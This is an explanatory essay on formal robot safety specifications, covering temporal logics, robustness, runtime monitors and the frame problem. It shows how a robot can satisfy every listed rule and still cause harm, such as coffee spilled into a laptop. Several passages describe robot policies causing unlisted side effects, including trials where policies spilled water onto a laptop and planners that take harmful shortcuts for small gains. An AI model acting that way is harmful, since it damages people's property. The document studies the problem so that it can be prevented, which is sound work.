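# Incomplete robot safety specifications and the side effects they do not list

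## Robot safety specifications and how they are checked

A robot safety specification is a list of rules, written in a formal language, that a robot must obey while it carries out a task. Typical rules limit contact force, keep the arm away from people, or forbid the robot to drop what it holds. Each rule has an exact meaning, so a computer can check from the record of a run whether the robot broke it. In 2026, several research groups built tests for household robots around such lists because the usual tests measure only how often a robot finishes its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a run that the usual tests count as a success even though the robot slams a bottle into a shelf on the way to its goal.

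A robot's policy is the program that controls it. At each step, the policy receives an observation, such as camera images and joint positions, and returns an action. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, defines VLAs as systems that take images and a natural-language instruction and directly generate the robot's control commands. This definition excludes models that only choose among ready-made skills.

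One run of a policy on a task is a rollout, and its record is a trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

Here s₀ is the initial state of the scene, a₀ is the first action, s₁ is the state that followed, and so on to the last step T. A state includes more than the camera images. In a simulator, it also includes the position of every object and the force of every contact. Safety checks in the simulator read the state directly, so they can detect a collision that no camera showed.

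### A mug, a laptop and three rules

Take a robot that has to carry a full mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop, and set it down on the far side while a person sits nearby. Its engineers have written three rules:

1. Distance: the robot always stays at least 0.5 m from the person.
2. Force: contact force always stays at or below 20 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a two-kilogram bag.
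3. Drop: the robot never drops the mug.

A trajectory has to satisfy all of them, so the specification is the three formulas joined by "and". Nothing in it mentions liquid.

A raw state is a long row of numbers, so a rule like "never drops the mug" is written using coarser descriptions called predicates. A predicate is a statement about one state that is either true or false. Engineers choose a finite set of predicates for the scene, usually written AP for "atomic propositions", and define a labelling function L that maps each state to the set of predicates true in it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) writes this function as L : S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP.

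Suppose the desk scene has three predicates: *held* (the gripper holds the mug), *dropped* (the mug has left the gripper and is falling) and *placed* (the mug stands at its destination). An uneventful run of five steps then becomes

{ }, {held}, {held}, {held}, {placed}

and a checker for the drop rule reads this sequence and nothing else. If two states have the same label, no formula over these predicates can tell them apart.

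Choosing the labels takes judgement, such as deciding when a slip becomes a drop. Fan and colleagues count 2 cm of downward motion in the gripper as evidence of a slipping grasp, before any obvious fall. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) bases its predicate for a stable grasp on the state of the grasp and the object's motion relative to the hand. It also adds short time windows to several predicates so that a flicker in the simulator does not count as an event.

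### Order and persistence: LTLf

Labels describe single moments, while the drop rule is about a whole run. Linear temporal logic on finite traces, LTLf, supplies the missing words. It takes over the syntax of a logic that computer scientists designed for programs that run for ever, and applies it to sequences that end. The definitions here follow De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. For any conditions p and q:

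- "Always p", written G p, is true if p holds at every step from now to the last. The drop rule is G ¬dropped, where ¬ means "not".
- "Eventually p", written F p, is true if p holds at some step from now on, the last one included. The robot's task is of this kind: F placed.
- "p until q", written p U q, is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. From the moment of the grasp, the run above satisfies held U placed.

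"Eventually" and "always" are defined using "until". "Eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" is short for "not (eventually not p)".

The operators become useful in combination. Huang and colleagues express grasp stability as

G (ObjGrasped → (StableGrasp U ObjReleased))

or in words: whenever the robot has grasped an object, the grasp stays stable until the robot releases it. This is one of ten templates that they sort into eight categories, from collisions to kitchen hygiene. The hygiene rule shows why order matters. Touching a clean bowl is harmless by itself and becomes a violation if the gripper touched raw food earlier and nobody has sanitised it since, and a check on single states cannot express that.

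Some familiar formulas change meaning when a run ends. In an endless run, "always eventually p" means that p keeps recurring. De Giacomo and Vardi show that in a finite run, the same formula means only that p holds at the last step. If an engineer copies the formula from a software textbook to write "the mug is always eventually upright", the specification requires the mug to be upright only at the last step.

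### Measured quantities: STL

The distance and force rules rest on measurements, and a yes-or-no answer throws away how close the robot came to the limit. Signal temporal logic, STL, which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced, keeps that information. Its predicates compare a measured signal with a threshold, and its temporal operators can carry time limits, such as "within the next two seconds". The distance rule becomes

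φ = G (dist(t) − 0.5 ≥ 0)

where dist(t) is the distance in metres between robot and person at time t.

Besides true or false, STL assigns each formula a signed number, its robustness. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, a tool for checking robots in simulation, set out the rules of calculation. A predicate of the form f ≥ 0 has robustness f. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the minimum over time, since one bad moment is enough to break it, and "eventually" takes the maximum. Here are five readings from one crossing of the desk:

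| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the person (m) | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| Margin over 0.5 m | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

The minimum of the second row is 0.12, so the run satisfies the distance rule with 12 cm to spare. If the third reading had been 0.46 m, the robustness would have been −0.04, violating the rule by 4 cm. A reading of exactly 0.5 m gives zero, which Fan and colleagues count as safe.

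The robustness of 0.12 in the desk example guarantees that any other run whose distance readings all stay within 12 cm of these also satisfies the rule. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define robustness as how far a signal can shift before the formula's truth value changes. They plot two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units", but one barely does, and a little noise would make it violate the rule.

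Fainekos and Pappas also account for what happens between sensor readings. If the sensor takes 20 readings a second and the distance between robot and person changes by at most 1 m per second, the true distance can fall no more than 2.5 cm below the lower of two neighbouring readings. The 12 cm margin is large enough to cover that drop, but a 1 cm margin would not be.

Robustness is hard to interpret when the rules use different units. If the largest contact force in the same run was 14 N, which is 6 N below the limit, joining the two rules by "and" takes the smaller of 0.12 metres and 6 newtons. The result has the right sign, but its size means very little. Fan and colleagues therefore divide each violation by a scale fixed for that rule and cap the result at 1. Their contact ceiling is 200 N and their threshold for a severe violation is 400 N, so a contact of 201 N scores 0.005 and one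 of 500 N scores 1. A pass-or-fail verdict would treat the two alike. The factor of two between the ceiling and the severe threshold is a heuristic borrowed from a standard for contact between humans and robots, and they state that equal scores on different rules do not mean equal harm.

### From formula to monitor

A monitor is a program that reads a trajectory and checks whether it violates a formula. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, distinguish online monitors, which follow a run as it happens, from offline monitors, which read a recording. They contrast both with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system and needs an exact model of it. A monitor does not need a model, so it suits a policy that is a large neural network, but its verdict covers only the runs it observes.

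Software can translate any LTLf formula into a monitor. The monitor is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one label per step and changes state according to a fixed table. The drop rule needs two states, "fine" and "violated". The machine starts in "fine" and stays there until a label contains *dropped*. It then moves to "violated" and remains there whatever labels follow.

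Checking grasp stability takes a state machine with three states. The machine stays idle until the robot grasps something, then enters a waiting state. A clean release returns it to idle, but if the grasp becomes unstable before the release, the machine moves to "violated". Huang and colleagues point out that a machine that stays in "violated" can record only one violation per run, so they reset it once the robot has recovered to count repeated violations. The monitor for the STL distance rule is even simpler. It stores the smallest margin so far and updates it with each reading.

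The "violated" state can be a dead end because all three desk rules are safety properties. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, characterise a safety property as one that forbids some "bad thing" that happens at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired afterwards. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, with no continuation in P.

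If a run violates "always p" (G p), then p is false at some step k. The part of the run up to and including step k is finite, with k + 1 states, and every continuation of it also violates G p because p is still false at step k. By contrast, no finite beginning rules out "eventually placed", because however long the robot has taken, it might still put the mug down at the next step.

Alpern and Schneider split p U q ("p until q") into a safety part, which requires that p not fail before q becomes true, and a part that requires q to become true at some point. The second part causes trouble in practice, as *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. Some of its tasks require the robot to put a lid on a container before moving it. Under an ordinary "until", a robot that never moves breaks this rule because the lid never goes on. *ManiGuard* uses a weaker "until" that allows q never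 to become true as long as p never fails, and every formula on its list has bad prefixes.

Not every rule that an engineer would call a safety rule has this form. One template of Huang and colleagues requires every released object to settle eventually. While the mug is still rocking, it has not broken that rule, so a monitor has to wait for a time limit or the end of the run. For rules that do have this form, Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022) recall in *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* that every safety property expressible in linear temporal logic is equivalent to a formula "always α", where α refers only to the present and the past, so it is enough to check α at each step.

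A bad prefix lets a monitor report a violation before the run ends, but compliance with a rule such as G ¬dropped can be confirmed only at the end. Bauer and colleagues give their monitors three outputs: false if no continuation could satisfy the formula, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. As long as more of the run may follow, a monitor for G ¬dropped can output only "false" or "inconclusive", because the robot could still drop the mug later. If the verdict is still "inconclusive" when the rollout ends, it becomes "satisfied", which means that the robot did not drop the mug in this run.

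### Success, compliance and harm

There are three separate things to ask about a finished run. Did the robot reach the task goal? Did the trajectory satisfy the written list? Did anything harmful happen? The answers can come apart in most of the ways one can think of:

| What happened at the desk | Goal reached | List satisfied | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug arrives full and the robot touches nothing else | yes | yes | no |
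| The arm presses on the desk with 23 N and leaves no mark | yes | no | no |
| The robot never moves | no | yes | no |
| The mug falls onto the laptop | no | no | yes |
| The mug tilts over the keyboard, spills, and arrives half empty | yes | yes | yes |

The 2026 benchmarks measure the first two columns separately. Peng and colleagues let the robot continue after a violation so that the task result and the safety verdict do not affect each other, then sort each rollout into one of the four combinations of the two. The last column is harder to fill in because monitors for the listed rules do not measure it. Fan and colleagues state that their safety rate measures compliance with the rules that apply to a task and does not certify physical safety. They name closeness to people, heat damage and actual spills among the hazards that would need further signals to detect.

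The bottom row of the table is the case that matters here. Let Φ be a specification and H the set of harmful trajectories. Φ is incomplete if some harmful trajectory satisfies it:

there is a τ in H such that τ ⊨ Φ

where τ ⊨ Φ means that τ satisfies Φ. In the spill, the robot came no closer to the person than 0.62 m, pressed on nothing with more than 14 N and kept hold of the mug throughout. Every formula holds, two of them with a comfortable margin, and there is coffee in the laptop. The desk specification is incomplete.

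Incompleteness in this sense is a fault of the list, so the list remains incomplete even if a careful policy never spills anything. The same list can also have a rule that is too strict, such as a force limit that the harmless 23 N press violates, but that is a separate fault. The definition also takes H as given, so someone has to judge, independently of the formulas, that coffee in a keyboard counts as harm.

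## How a robot can satisfy every formula and still cause harm

Spilling the coffee violates none of the three desk rules because it changes nothing they refer to. The same is true of any other rule that uses only the same predicates, and the proof is a few lines long.

### Same labels, same verdict

It helps to turn the distance and force limits into predicates as well. Let *far* be true when the robot is at least 0.5 m from the person, and *gentle* when contact force is at most 20 N. A clean delivery then has the labels

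{far, gentle}, {far, gentle, held}, {far, gentle, held}, {far, gentle, held}, {far, gentle, placed}

In a second run, the wrist tips the mug 60 degrees over the keyboard, turns it upright and carries on. Distance, force and grip again stay within the rules, so the labels are the same five sets in the same order as in the first run.

Two trajectories τ and τ′ have the same sequence of labels if both end at step T and L(sᵢ) = L(s′ᵢ) for every i. In that case, every LTLf formula over that vocabulary has the same truth value at step i of τ as at step i of τ′, for every i.

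The proof is by induction on how the formula is built. The grammar in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) has five forms: a single predicate, "not", "and", "until" and "next". "Next", written X φ, is true if there is a next step and φ is true there. "Or", "always" and "eventually" are abbreviations for combinations of these forms, so the proof doesn't need separate cases for them.

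- A predicate a is true at step i exactly when a belongs to the label of step i. The two labels are the same set.
- The truth of ¬φ and of φ ∧ ψ at step i depends only on the truth of φ and ψ at step i. By the induction hypothesis, the two runs agree on those.
- X φ is true at step i when i < T and φ is true at step i + 1. Both runs have the same T, and they agree on φ at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i when there is a step j, from i to T, where ψ is true and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1. The runs agree on φ and ψ at all these steps, so a j that works for one works for the other.

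Every formula is built in finitely many such steps, so the claim holds for all formulas. Whether a formula is true at step 0 of the run determines whether the whole run satisfies it.

The same argument works for STL if the two runs have identical measured signals. Robustness depends only on those signals, so it is the same for both runs. In practice the signals may differ a little. For example, a force sensor in the wrist would register that a half-empty mug is lighter, but no rule on the desk list makes a light mug a violation.

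Any formula in this vocabulary that rejects the delivery that soaks the laptop therefore also rejects the clean delivery, however complex its temporal logic.

Conversely, if two label sequences differ anywhere, some formula is true of one and false of the other, because an LTLf formula can specify the exact label at every step and where the sequence ends. A rollout has a step limit and a vocabulary is finite, so only finitely many sequences are possible, and an engineer could in principle forbid each bad one individually. Formulas can therefore separate the harmful runs from the harmless ones exactly when no harmful run has the same label sequence as a harmless one. Forbidding sequences individually is impractical, though, since five predicates and 200 steps allow up to 32²⁰⁰ of them.

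### Where the harm drops out

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but there are many other side effects like this, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise them all. They argue that a reward function, the score a robot learns to maximise, implicitly gives no weight to any aspect of the surroundings it leaves out. Similarly, a robot can satisfy every formula in a safety specification and still cause a harm that none of them covers. How to fix the specification depends on where that harm was left out.

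In the easy cases, the labels already differ between the harmful run and the clean one, and only a formula is missing. Suppose the desk simulator computes a predicate *upright* for the mug because the task requires the mug to stand upright at the end, but no safety rule mentions it. Adding the rule G (held → upright) would reject the tipped run and keep the clean one. The predicate library of Peng and colleagues includes checks for spills onto surfaces and for carrying things over a forbidden zone, but none of their released formulas uses either. Sometimes the omission is deliberate. Huang and colleagues compute whether the robot puts clean food on a contaminated surface, but they leave the result out of their placement rules to avoid counting the same hazard twice, because their kitchen tasks begin with raw food already on boards and counters and a separate rule scores contamination.

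A rule may also protect the wrong objects. If the engineers write G ¬wet(laptop) and the coffee lands on a passport, the robot still satisfies every rule on the list. If the simulator computes *wet* for every object, the engineers can fix this by stating the rule for all objects that liquid damages. Huang and colleagues write their semantic rules this way, using properties such as "fragile" or "raw" instead of object names, and they maintain a catalogue of 262 kinds of object and fixture with 60 properties. This takes much less work than writing a rule for each object, but it won't protect the passport unless somebody has tagged it in the catalogue as something liquid damages.

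Their rules also differ in which objects they cover. The contact rule covers the whole scene but allows any touch of up to 20 frames (one second). The rules on grasping, releasing and containment cover only objects that the robot might be handling for the task. So if the robot's elbow touches a vase for half a second and knocks it off the counter, the robot might not violate any of these rules.

A robot can also satisfy a rule because the rule's trigger never occurs. Suppose the engineers did think about liquid and wrote G (pouring → over_tray), where *pouring* is true only while the robot carries out an instruction to pour. If the mug tips during transport, *pouring* is false throughout, so the implication is true at every step and the rule is vacuously satisfied. Engineers can fix this by tying the trigger to a physical event, such as a tilt beyond some angle, instead of to the instructed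 action. Counting how often each rule is triggered reveals the problem. Huang and colleagues divide violations by this count, and their cross-contamination rule is never triggered on LIBERO, a collection of tabletop tasks. A policy's lack of violations on LIBERO is therefore no evidence that it avoids cross-contamination.

The original desk list is harder to fix because none of its predicates describes liquid. The engineers must first add a predicate, such as *spilled*, and then add the formula G ¬spilled. The new predicate changes no verdict until a formula uses it, and it distinguishes only some of the runs that previously had identical labels. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, *spilled* becomes true when a container has lost more than 15% of its liquid. A mug holding 300 ml can therefore lose 45 ml, enough to damage a keyboard, without making *spilled* true. The predicate also doesn't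 record where the liquid went, so coffee on a tray gets the same label as coffee in the laptop.

A robot can also spill a drink while staying within its tilt limit. Peng and colleagues count a liquid container as upright up to 15 degrees. At that angle, the coffee in a mug 8 cm wide rises by about 1.1 cm on the low side (4 cm × tan 15°), so a mug filled to within a centimetre of the brim spills while its label still includes *upright*.

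Some harm happens after the last labeled step of a run. The robot sets the mug down with part of its base over the edge of the desk, which makes the goal predicate true, and the run ends. Peng and colleagues, for example, stop a run once the goal has held for ten consecutive steps. If the mug falls a minute later, when the person closes the laptop, no formula can cover the fall.

A longer recording would catch a mug that rocks for three seconds and topples, but not one that stays up until something nudges it. To catch the second case, the engineers need a predicate about the final state that stands in for the later harm, such as "the mug's centre of mass is at least 2 cm inside the edge". Huang and colleagues, who also had to pick a cut-off, give a released object five seconds to settle. They did not extend this for the slow cases because 22% of those had still not settled when the recording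 stopped.

Finally, the simulator may have no way to represent the harm. Many simulators model a full mug as a solid body, so nothing comes out when it tips. The labelling function reads simulator states, and none of these states contains spilled coffee, so an engineer cannot define *spilled*.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, ran into this limit when they built a system that tracks damage to every object in a household scene. The system scores burning and soaking as well as impacts in the OmniGibson simulator, which models temperature and liquids, but it scores only mechanical damage in the RoboCasa simulator. The remedies are to use a different simulator, test on a real robot, or check a stand-in for the missing quantity. Huang and colleagues use a stand-in for taps and coffee machines whose liquid is not physically simulated. They check that the cup is upright and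 under the outlet, so a cup that overflows would pass.

### What each added rule costs

When a gap comes to light, the natural response is another rule. Write Acc(Φ) for the set of trajectories that satisfy Φ. A conjunction is true only if both of its parts are, as *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) also has it, so adding a formula ψ gives

Acc(Φ ∧ ψ) = Acc(Φ) ∩ Acc(ψ) ⊆ Acc(Φ)

Adding a rule never admits a run that the old list rejected, whether that run was harmful or, like the 23 N press on the desk, harmless. The new rule may also reject more harmless runs. In *Is a formal specification complete?*, a Cambridge lecture note on checking hardware designs, Greaves describes a designer who knows that the list still permits wrong behaviour: "He can go on adding more assertions, but when does he stop?"

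In the desk example, even one added rule can be too many. Suppose the engineers, worried about the laptop, require the robot to stay 0.4 m away from it, in addition to staying 0.5 m from the person. The person and the laptop are 0.8 m apart horizontally, and the only route for the mug runs between them. When the gripper crosses the line from the person to the laptop, its horizontal distances to the two add up to 0.8 m. The rules together require at least 0.9 m, so no run that delivers the mug can satisfy them all.

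Some runs still satisfy Φ, because a robot that never moves breaks no rule. A test for contradictions must therefore include the task and check whether any sequence of labels satisfies Φ ∧ F placed. Software can decide this for any LTLf formula, but the check can be slow in the worst case, because the problem is PSPACE-complete in general and NP-complete for sequences of bounded length, according to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*.

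The test finds rules that logically contradict each other, such as one that the robot may carry only lidded mugs and another that hot drinks stay uncovered. It does not find the blocked route at the desk, because the predicates for "far enough from the person" and "far enough from the laptop" can logically both be true at every step of a delivery, and only the furniture prevents it. To show that the task can be done under a list of rules, someone has to produce a run that reaches the goal without violating any of them. Peng and colleagues released 40 such demonstrations for each of the 200 basic tasks in their benchmark.

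A single formula can be both too strict and too lax. Huang and colleagues found this with their grasp stability template, which requires a grasp to stay stable until the robot releases the object. The template fails a run that ends while the robot is still holding the object correctly, because the release never comes. Adding another rule could not fix this error, because the template is already too strict. The template also passes a run in which the object slips out of a closing gripper and lands, because the sensor signals look like a release. They replaced it with two formulas. One uses the weak "until" and checks that the object does not shift in the hand, and the other checks that if a grasp ends, it ends in a real release. Rewrites like this turned their ten templates into 20 working specifications.

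Thresholds inside predicates involve the same trade-off. Huang and colleagues tolerate brief touches so that a harmless graze does not make a run fail. Their monitor agreed with human reviewers on all 100 audited cases at tolerances up to 20 frames, but on only 75% of them at 40 frames.

With a fixed vocabulary, then, extra rules can only trade missed harm for false alarms, but a better vocabulary can reduce both. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare carrying a cup of water over a laptop, which is unsafe, with carrying a dry sponge over it, which is fine. If no predicate records what is in the gripper, a rule about the space above the laptop has to forbid both or allow both. Brunke and colleagues make the rule depend on what the robot is holding, and they note that such constraints are tedious to write by hand because they change with every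 object and scene.

Another option is to replace the ban with a penalty. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) keeps collision avoidance as a hard rule and adds a penalty for every stretch of the path where a spill would do damage. The planner can still cross above the laptop if there is no other way, so the task stays possible, but the robot may take a risk that a hard rule would have excluded. The opposite extreme is a single rule that nothing except the mug may change, which forbids leaving a ring of condensation on the desk as well as ruining the laptop.

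### The objection that most omissions are harmless

By the definition used so far, practically every specification is incomplete. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, call the incompleteness of any model inevitable in complex real-world settings. If a gap in the list were enough to make a robot unsafe, almost no robot would count as safe, and the word would not help anyone decide whether to switch one on. Some gaps are harmless. The desk list has no rule against flooding the building, for example, but an arm on a desk has no means of doing that.

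Put exactly, the objection is that the definition leaves out the robot. Let R be the set of trajectories that a particular policy can produce in a particular setting. Unlisted harm can happen only if some trajectory is in R, is harmful and satisfies the list:

R ∩ H ∩ Acc(Φ) ≠ ∅

A specification is incomplete if H and Acc(Φ) overlap, but that doesn't mean the robot will cause harm. If all the mugs are empty, for example, R contains no spills, so the missing rule about liquid makes no difference.

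Lee and colleagues give a less trivial case, in which a shelf between the cup and the laptop catches any spill. Their risk measure decays as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the length of the shortest path through free space from the cup to the laptop and σ sets how far the danger spreads. Suppose the cup is 30 cm directly above the laptop, but the shortest path around the shelf is 90 cm. With σ = 0.2 m, the top of their usual range for tabletops, the factor is 0.32 without the shelf and about 0.00004 with it. The same cup movement, checked against the same incomplete list, is therefore hazardous without the shelf and nearly harmless with it.

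The objection is correct, so nobody can call a robot unsafe from its list of formulas alone. But it is less reassuring as a defence of a particular robot, because an engineer normally has to think of a harm before arguing that the robot cannot cause it, and the omissions that cause trouble are mostly the ones nobody thought of. Someone can check that the mugs in the cupboard are empty, but cannot run a similar check for a hazard that nobody has identified.

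The side effects that a specification misses can also change with the setting. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a designer, Alice, who does not consider that her robot might encounter lava and so leaves it out of the reward function. When the robot encounters lava in the real world, its reward function gives it no reason to avoid it. Similarly, a desk robot that passed its checks with empty mugs can spill a full one and still satisfy every formula.

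Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent optimising a narrow objective may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. If the straight line to the far side of the desk passes over the keyboard and no rule or cost counts against it, an efficient planner will take that line every time rather than pick at random from the paths the specification allows.

Hardware trials provide some evidence that spills of this kind can easily happen. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy to shelve a cereal box and another to pour water, both in simulation, using demonstrations by people who had no information about damage. They then ran each policy ten times on a real arm. They recorded unsafe behaviour in 75% of the trials, including toppling fragile objects and spilling water onto a laptop. This figure does not estimate how often such behaviour would occur in a home, because there were only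 twenty trials and the researchers had chosen scenes with something to damage.

The best arguments that a robot cannot reach a harmful outcome do not require naming each hazard. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a cleaning robot should never carry a bucket of water near delicate electronics, even if it does not plan to use the water there. Limiting what the robot carries, how hard it can push or where it can go removes whole classes of trajectories from R, including harmful ones that nobody has listed. If the operators of the desk robot let it carry only empty or sealed mugs, they protect the laptop, the passport and anything else on the desk from coffee, but the robot can no longer carry an open cup of coffee.

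## The frame problem and the rule that nothing else may change

A single rule that nothing except the mug may change would protect the laptop, the passport and the vase without naming any of them. The idea is older than robot safety specifications: researchers who wanted computers to reason about actions needed a way to write "and nothing else changes" in logic, and they took about two decades to find a compact one. They wanted to describe actions, not restrict them, but much of what they learned also applies to a rule for robots.

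### What an action leaves alone

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the frame problem in 1969. In a later abstract, *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy described it as the problem of giving rules for the effects of actions without having to state every fact that stays the same. In one of the original examples, a computer should be able to prove that if a person looks up a number in the phone book and dials it, a conversation will follow. The proof fails because dialling requires a telephone, and the premises don't rule out that the person lost the telephone while looking up the number.

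The example uses the situation calculus, a logic for worlds in which every change results from a named action. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, a set of lecture slides, write do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A fact that can vary has the situation as its last argument, so Dry(laptop, s) means that the laptop is dry in situation s. An effect axiom states what an action changes:

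Fragile(x) → Broken(x, do(drop(r, x), s))

If robot r drops a fragile object x, then x is broken afterwards. Nothing follows from this about the object's colour. To prove that the pieces of a blue mug are still blue, one needs a frame axiom as well:

Colour(x, c, s) → Colour(x, c, do(drop(r, x), s))

Describing even a small kitchen takes many frame axioms. If the robot has 20 actions, such as opening the drawer or turning on the tap, and 50 facts can change, there are 1,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, 40 effect axioms describe all the changes, and in the other 960 pairs the action leaves the fact alone. Each of those pairs needs two frame axioms, one for a true fact that stays true and one for a false fact that stays false, for a total of 1,920. Brachman and Levesque's estimate of 2 × actions × facts gives 2,000. Adding a toaster with three changeable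 facts of its own requires about 120 more, nearly all of them about actions unrelated to toasters.

### One axiom for a dry laptop

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, replaced the frame axioms with a single "successor state axiom" for each fact. The construction, as Brachman and Levesque set it out, is easy to follow for the fact that the laptop is dry. Suppose two of the kitchen's actions affect it. Wiping an object dries it, and tipping a full cup above an object wets it:

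Dry(x, do(wipe(x), s))

Full(c, s) ∧ Above(c, x, s) → ¬Dry(x, do(tip(c), s))

The next step is an assumption: these are the only ways in which an object becomes dry or wet. If the laptop was dry before an action and wet after it, the action must have been the tipping of a full cup above it. Combining the effects with this assumption gives the successor state axiom:

Dry(laptop, do(a, s)) ↔ a = wipe(laptop) ∨ [Dry(laptop, s) ∧ ¬∃c (a = tip(c) ∧ Full(c, s) ∧ Above(c, laptop, s))]

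In words, the laptop is dry after an action if and only if the action was wiping it, or it was dry before and the action was not tipping a full cup above it. If different action names stand for different actions, opening the drawer is neither wiping nor tipping, so the laptop is dry afterwards if and only if it was dry before. The same is true of the other 17 actions that don't affect the laptop, so this one axiom replaces 36. Describing the whole kitchen takes 50 successor state axioms, 20 axioms stating when each action is possible, and some axioms about names.

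Reiter's subtitle begins "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)", and the solution depends on several conditions. The axiom stays short only if few actions affect the fact. The conditions on the world are more serious. Brachman and Levesque's version requires a complete list of effects, actions whose outcome is certain, one action at a time, and no hidden outside events. Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990), which covers a related method, starts from a room in which a man, a robot and a cat are the only possible agents.

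On a real desk, a cracked mug can leak onto the laptop, or a visitor can knock over a glass. Neither event is on the list, so a program using the axiom would conclude that a wet laptop is dry. To avoid this error, someone has to list every way a laptop can get wet, which is much like listing every hazard for a safety specification. In *Abandoning the Completeness Assumptions*, Tenenberg rejects the demand for complete knowledge and proposes using probabilities estimated from data instead.

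Working out what stays the same also takes computing time. According to *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999), successor state axioms solve the problem of representing what stays the same but not the problem of inferring it. A program that looks ten actions ahead may still have to carry each of the 50 facts forward ten times.

### Indirect effects and endless preconditions

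Listing effects is hard even when nobody interferes, because one change causes others. This is the ramification problem. Ginsberg and Smith illustrate it in *Reasoning About Action II* with a robot that moves a bookcase. Moving the bookcase also moves everything on its shelves, and the bookcase may end up covering a picture or a ventilation duct. If it covers a duct and the room's only other duct is already blocked, the room becomes stuffy. On the desk, a robot that slides the laptop aside to make room for the mug also drags the charging cable, which may pull over a glass.

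Ginsberg and Smith propose to work out an action's indirect effects from general laws, such as "the room is stuffy exactly when both ducts are blocked". They add the direct effect to the description of the room, keep the laws, and keep as many old facts as are consistent with both. The result is the nearest possible world in which the action has succeeded.

Ginsberg and Smith themselves showed that two different worlds can be equally near the original one. *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett, 1988) discusses such a case. Aunt Agatha's robot servant, Tyro, puts her television on one of the two air ducts in her living room while a newspaper lies on the other. Either the newspaper stays and the room becomes stuffy, or the newspaper flies off and the air stays fresh. Both outcomes keep change to a minimum, and Winslett accepts both as reasonable.

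In another case, Tyro takes the television off a duct and puts it on the floor. Winslett's own method, which minimises changes to the world instead of changes to its description, returns six possible outcomes. In some, the bird cage moves to the other duct. Only the expected outcome, in which everything but the television stays put, remains once Winslett gives keeping objects in place priority over keeping the air the same. A rule that a robot should change as little as possible needs the same kind of ranking, because somebody has to decide whether moving a newspaper is better or worse than making the room stuffy.

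The laws are not enough by themselves either, because they relate facts without stating which one causes the other. Opening a window freshens the air but does not lift the television off its duct. *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* adds a predicate for one fact being caused to hold. Philosophers ask a broader question, which *The Frame Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as whether one can, even in principle, limit the reasoning needed to work out an action's consequences. For example, a robot about to slide a laptop has to stop working out what will happen to the cable at some point.

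The qualification problem concerns what has to be true for an action to work. Starting a car requires turning the key, but also fuel, a connected battery, intact wiring and, in McCarthy's example, no potato in the tailpipe. Carrying coffee safely requires a firm grip, but also a mug that is not overfull, a handle that does not come off and a saucer that has not stuck to the bottom. Ginsberg and Smith divide the problem into three difficulties. The language may be unable to express some preconditions, there may be too many to write down, and checking them all may take too long. They address the last two and set aside the first, which the desk list also faces because it has no predicate for liquid.

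One response is to assume that the known obstacles are the only ones. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, formally defined this kind of jumping to conclusions. The assumption is sensible when starting a car, because being wrong does little harm, but a wrong guess about a full mug may ruin a laptop.

A single law can also lead to either problem. Suppose the robot tries to put the mug where a glass is standing. Two objects cannot occupy the same place, so either the glass stops the mug and the delivery fails, or the arm knocks the glass aside and breaks it. Ginsberg and Smith use toy blocks to make the point that the law alone does not determine whether the obstacle blocks the move or the arm is strong enough to squash it.

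### Describing and requiring

Even a perfect solution to the frame problem would not protect the laptop. The successor state axiom above correctly predicts that tipping a full mug over the laptop wets it, but does not forbid the robot from tipping the mug. To forbid that, the engineers need a requirement, such as G dry(laptop). If the laptop gets wet during a run, the robot has broken this requirement, whereas a false frame axiom means the engineers have misunderstood the world and should correct their model.

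In Reiter's scheme, a fact that no effect axiom mentions stays as it was, whereas in a safety specification, a fact that no formula mentions may change in any way. Hagelstein and Roelants, in *Reconciling Operational and Declarative Specifications*, describe the frame problem for specifications in this second sense, as the need to forbid unwanted changes explicitly.

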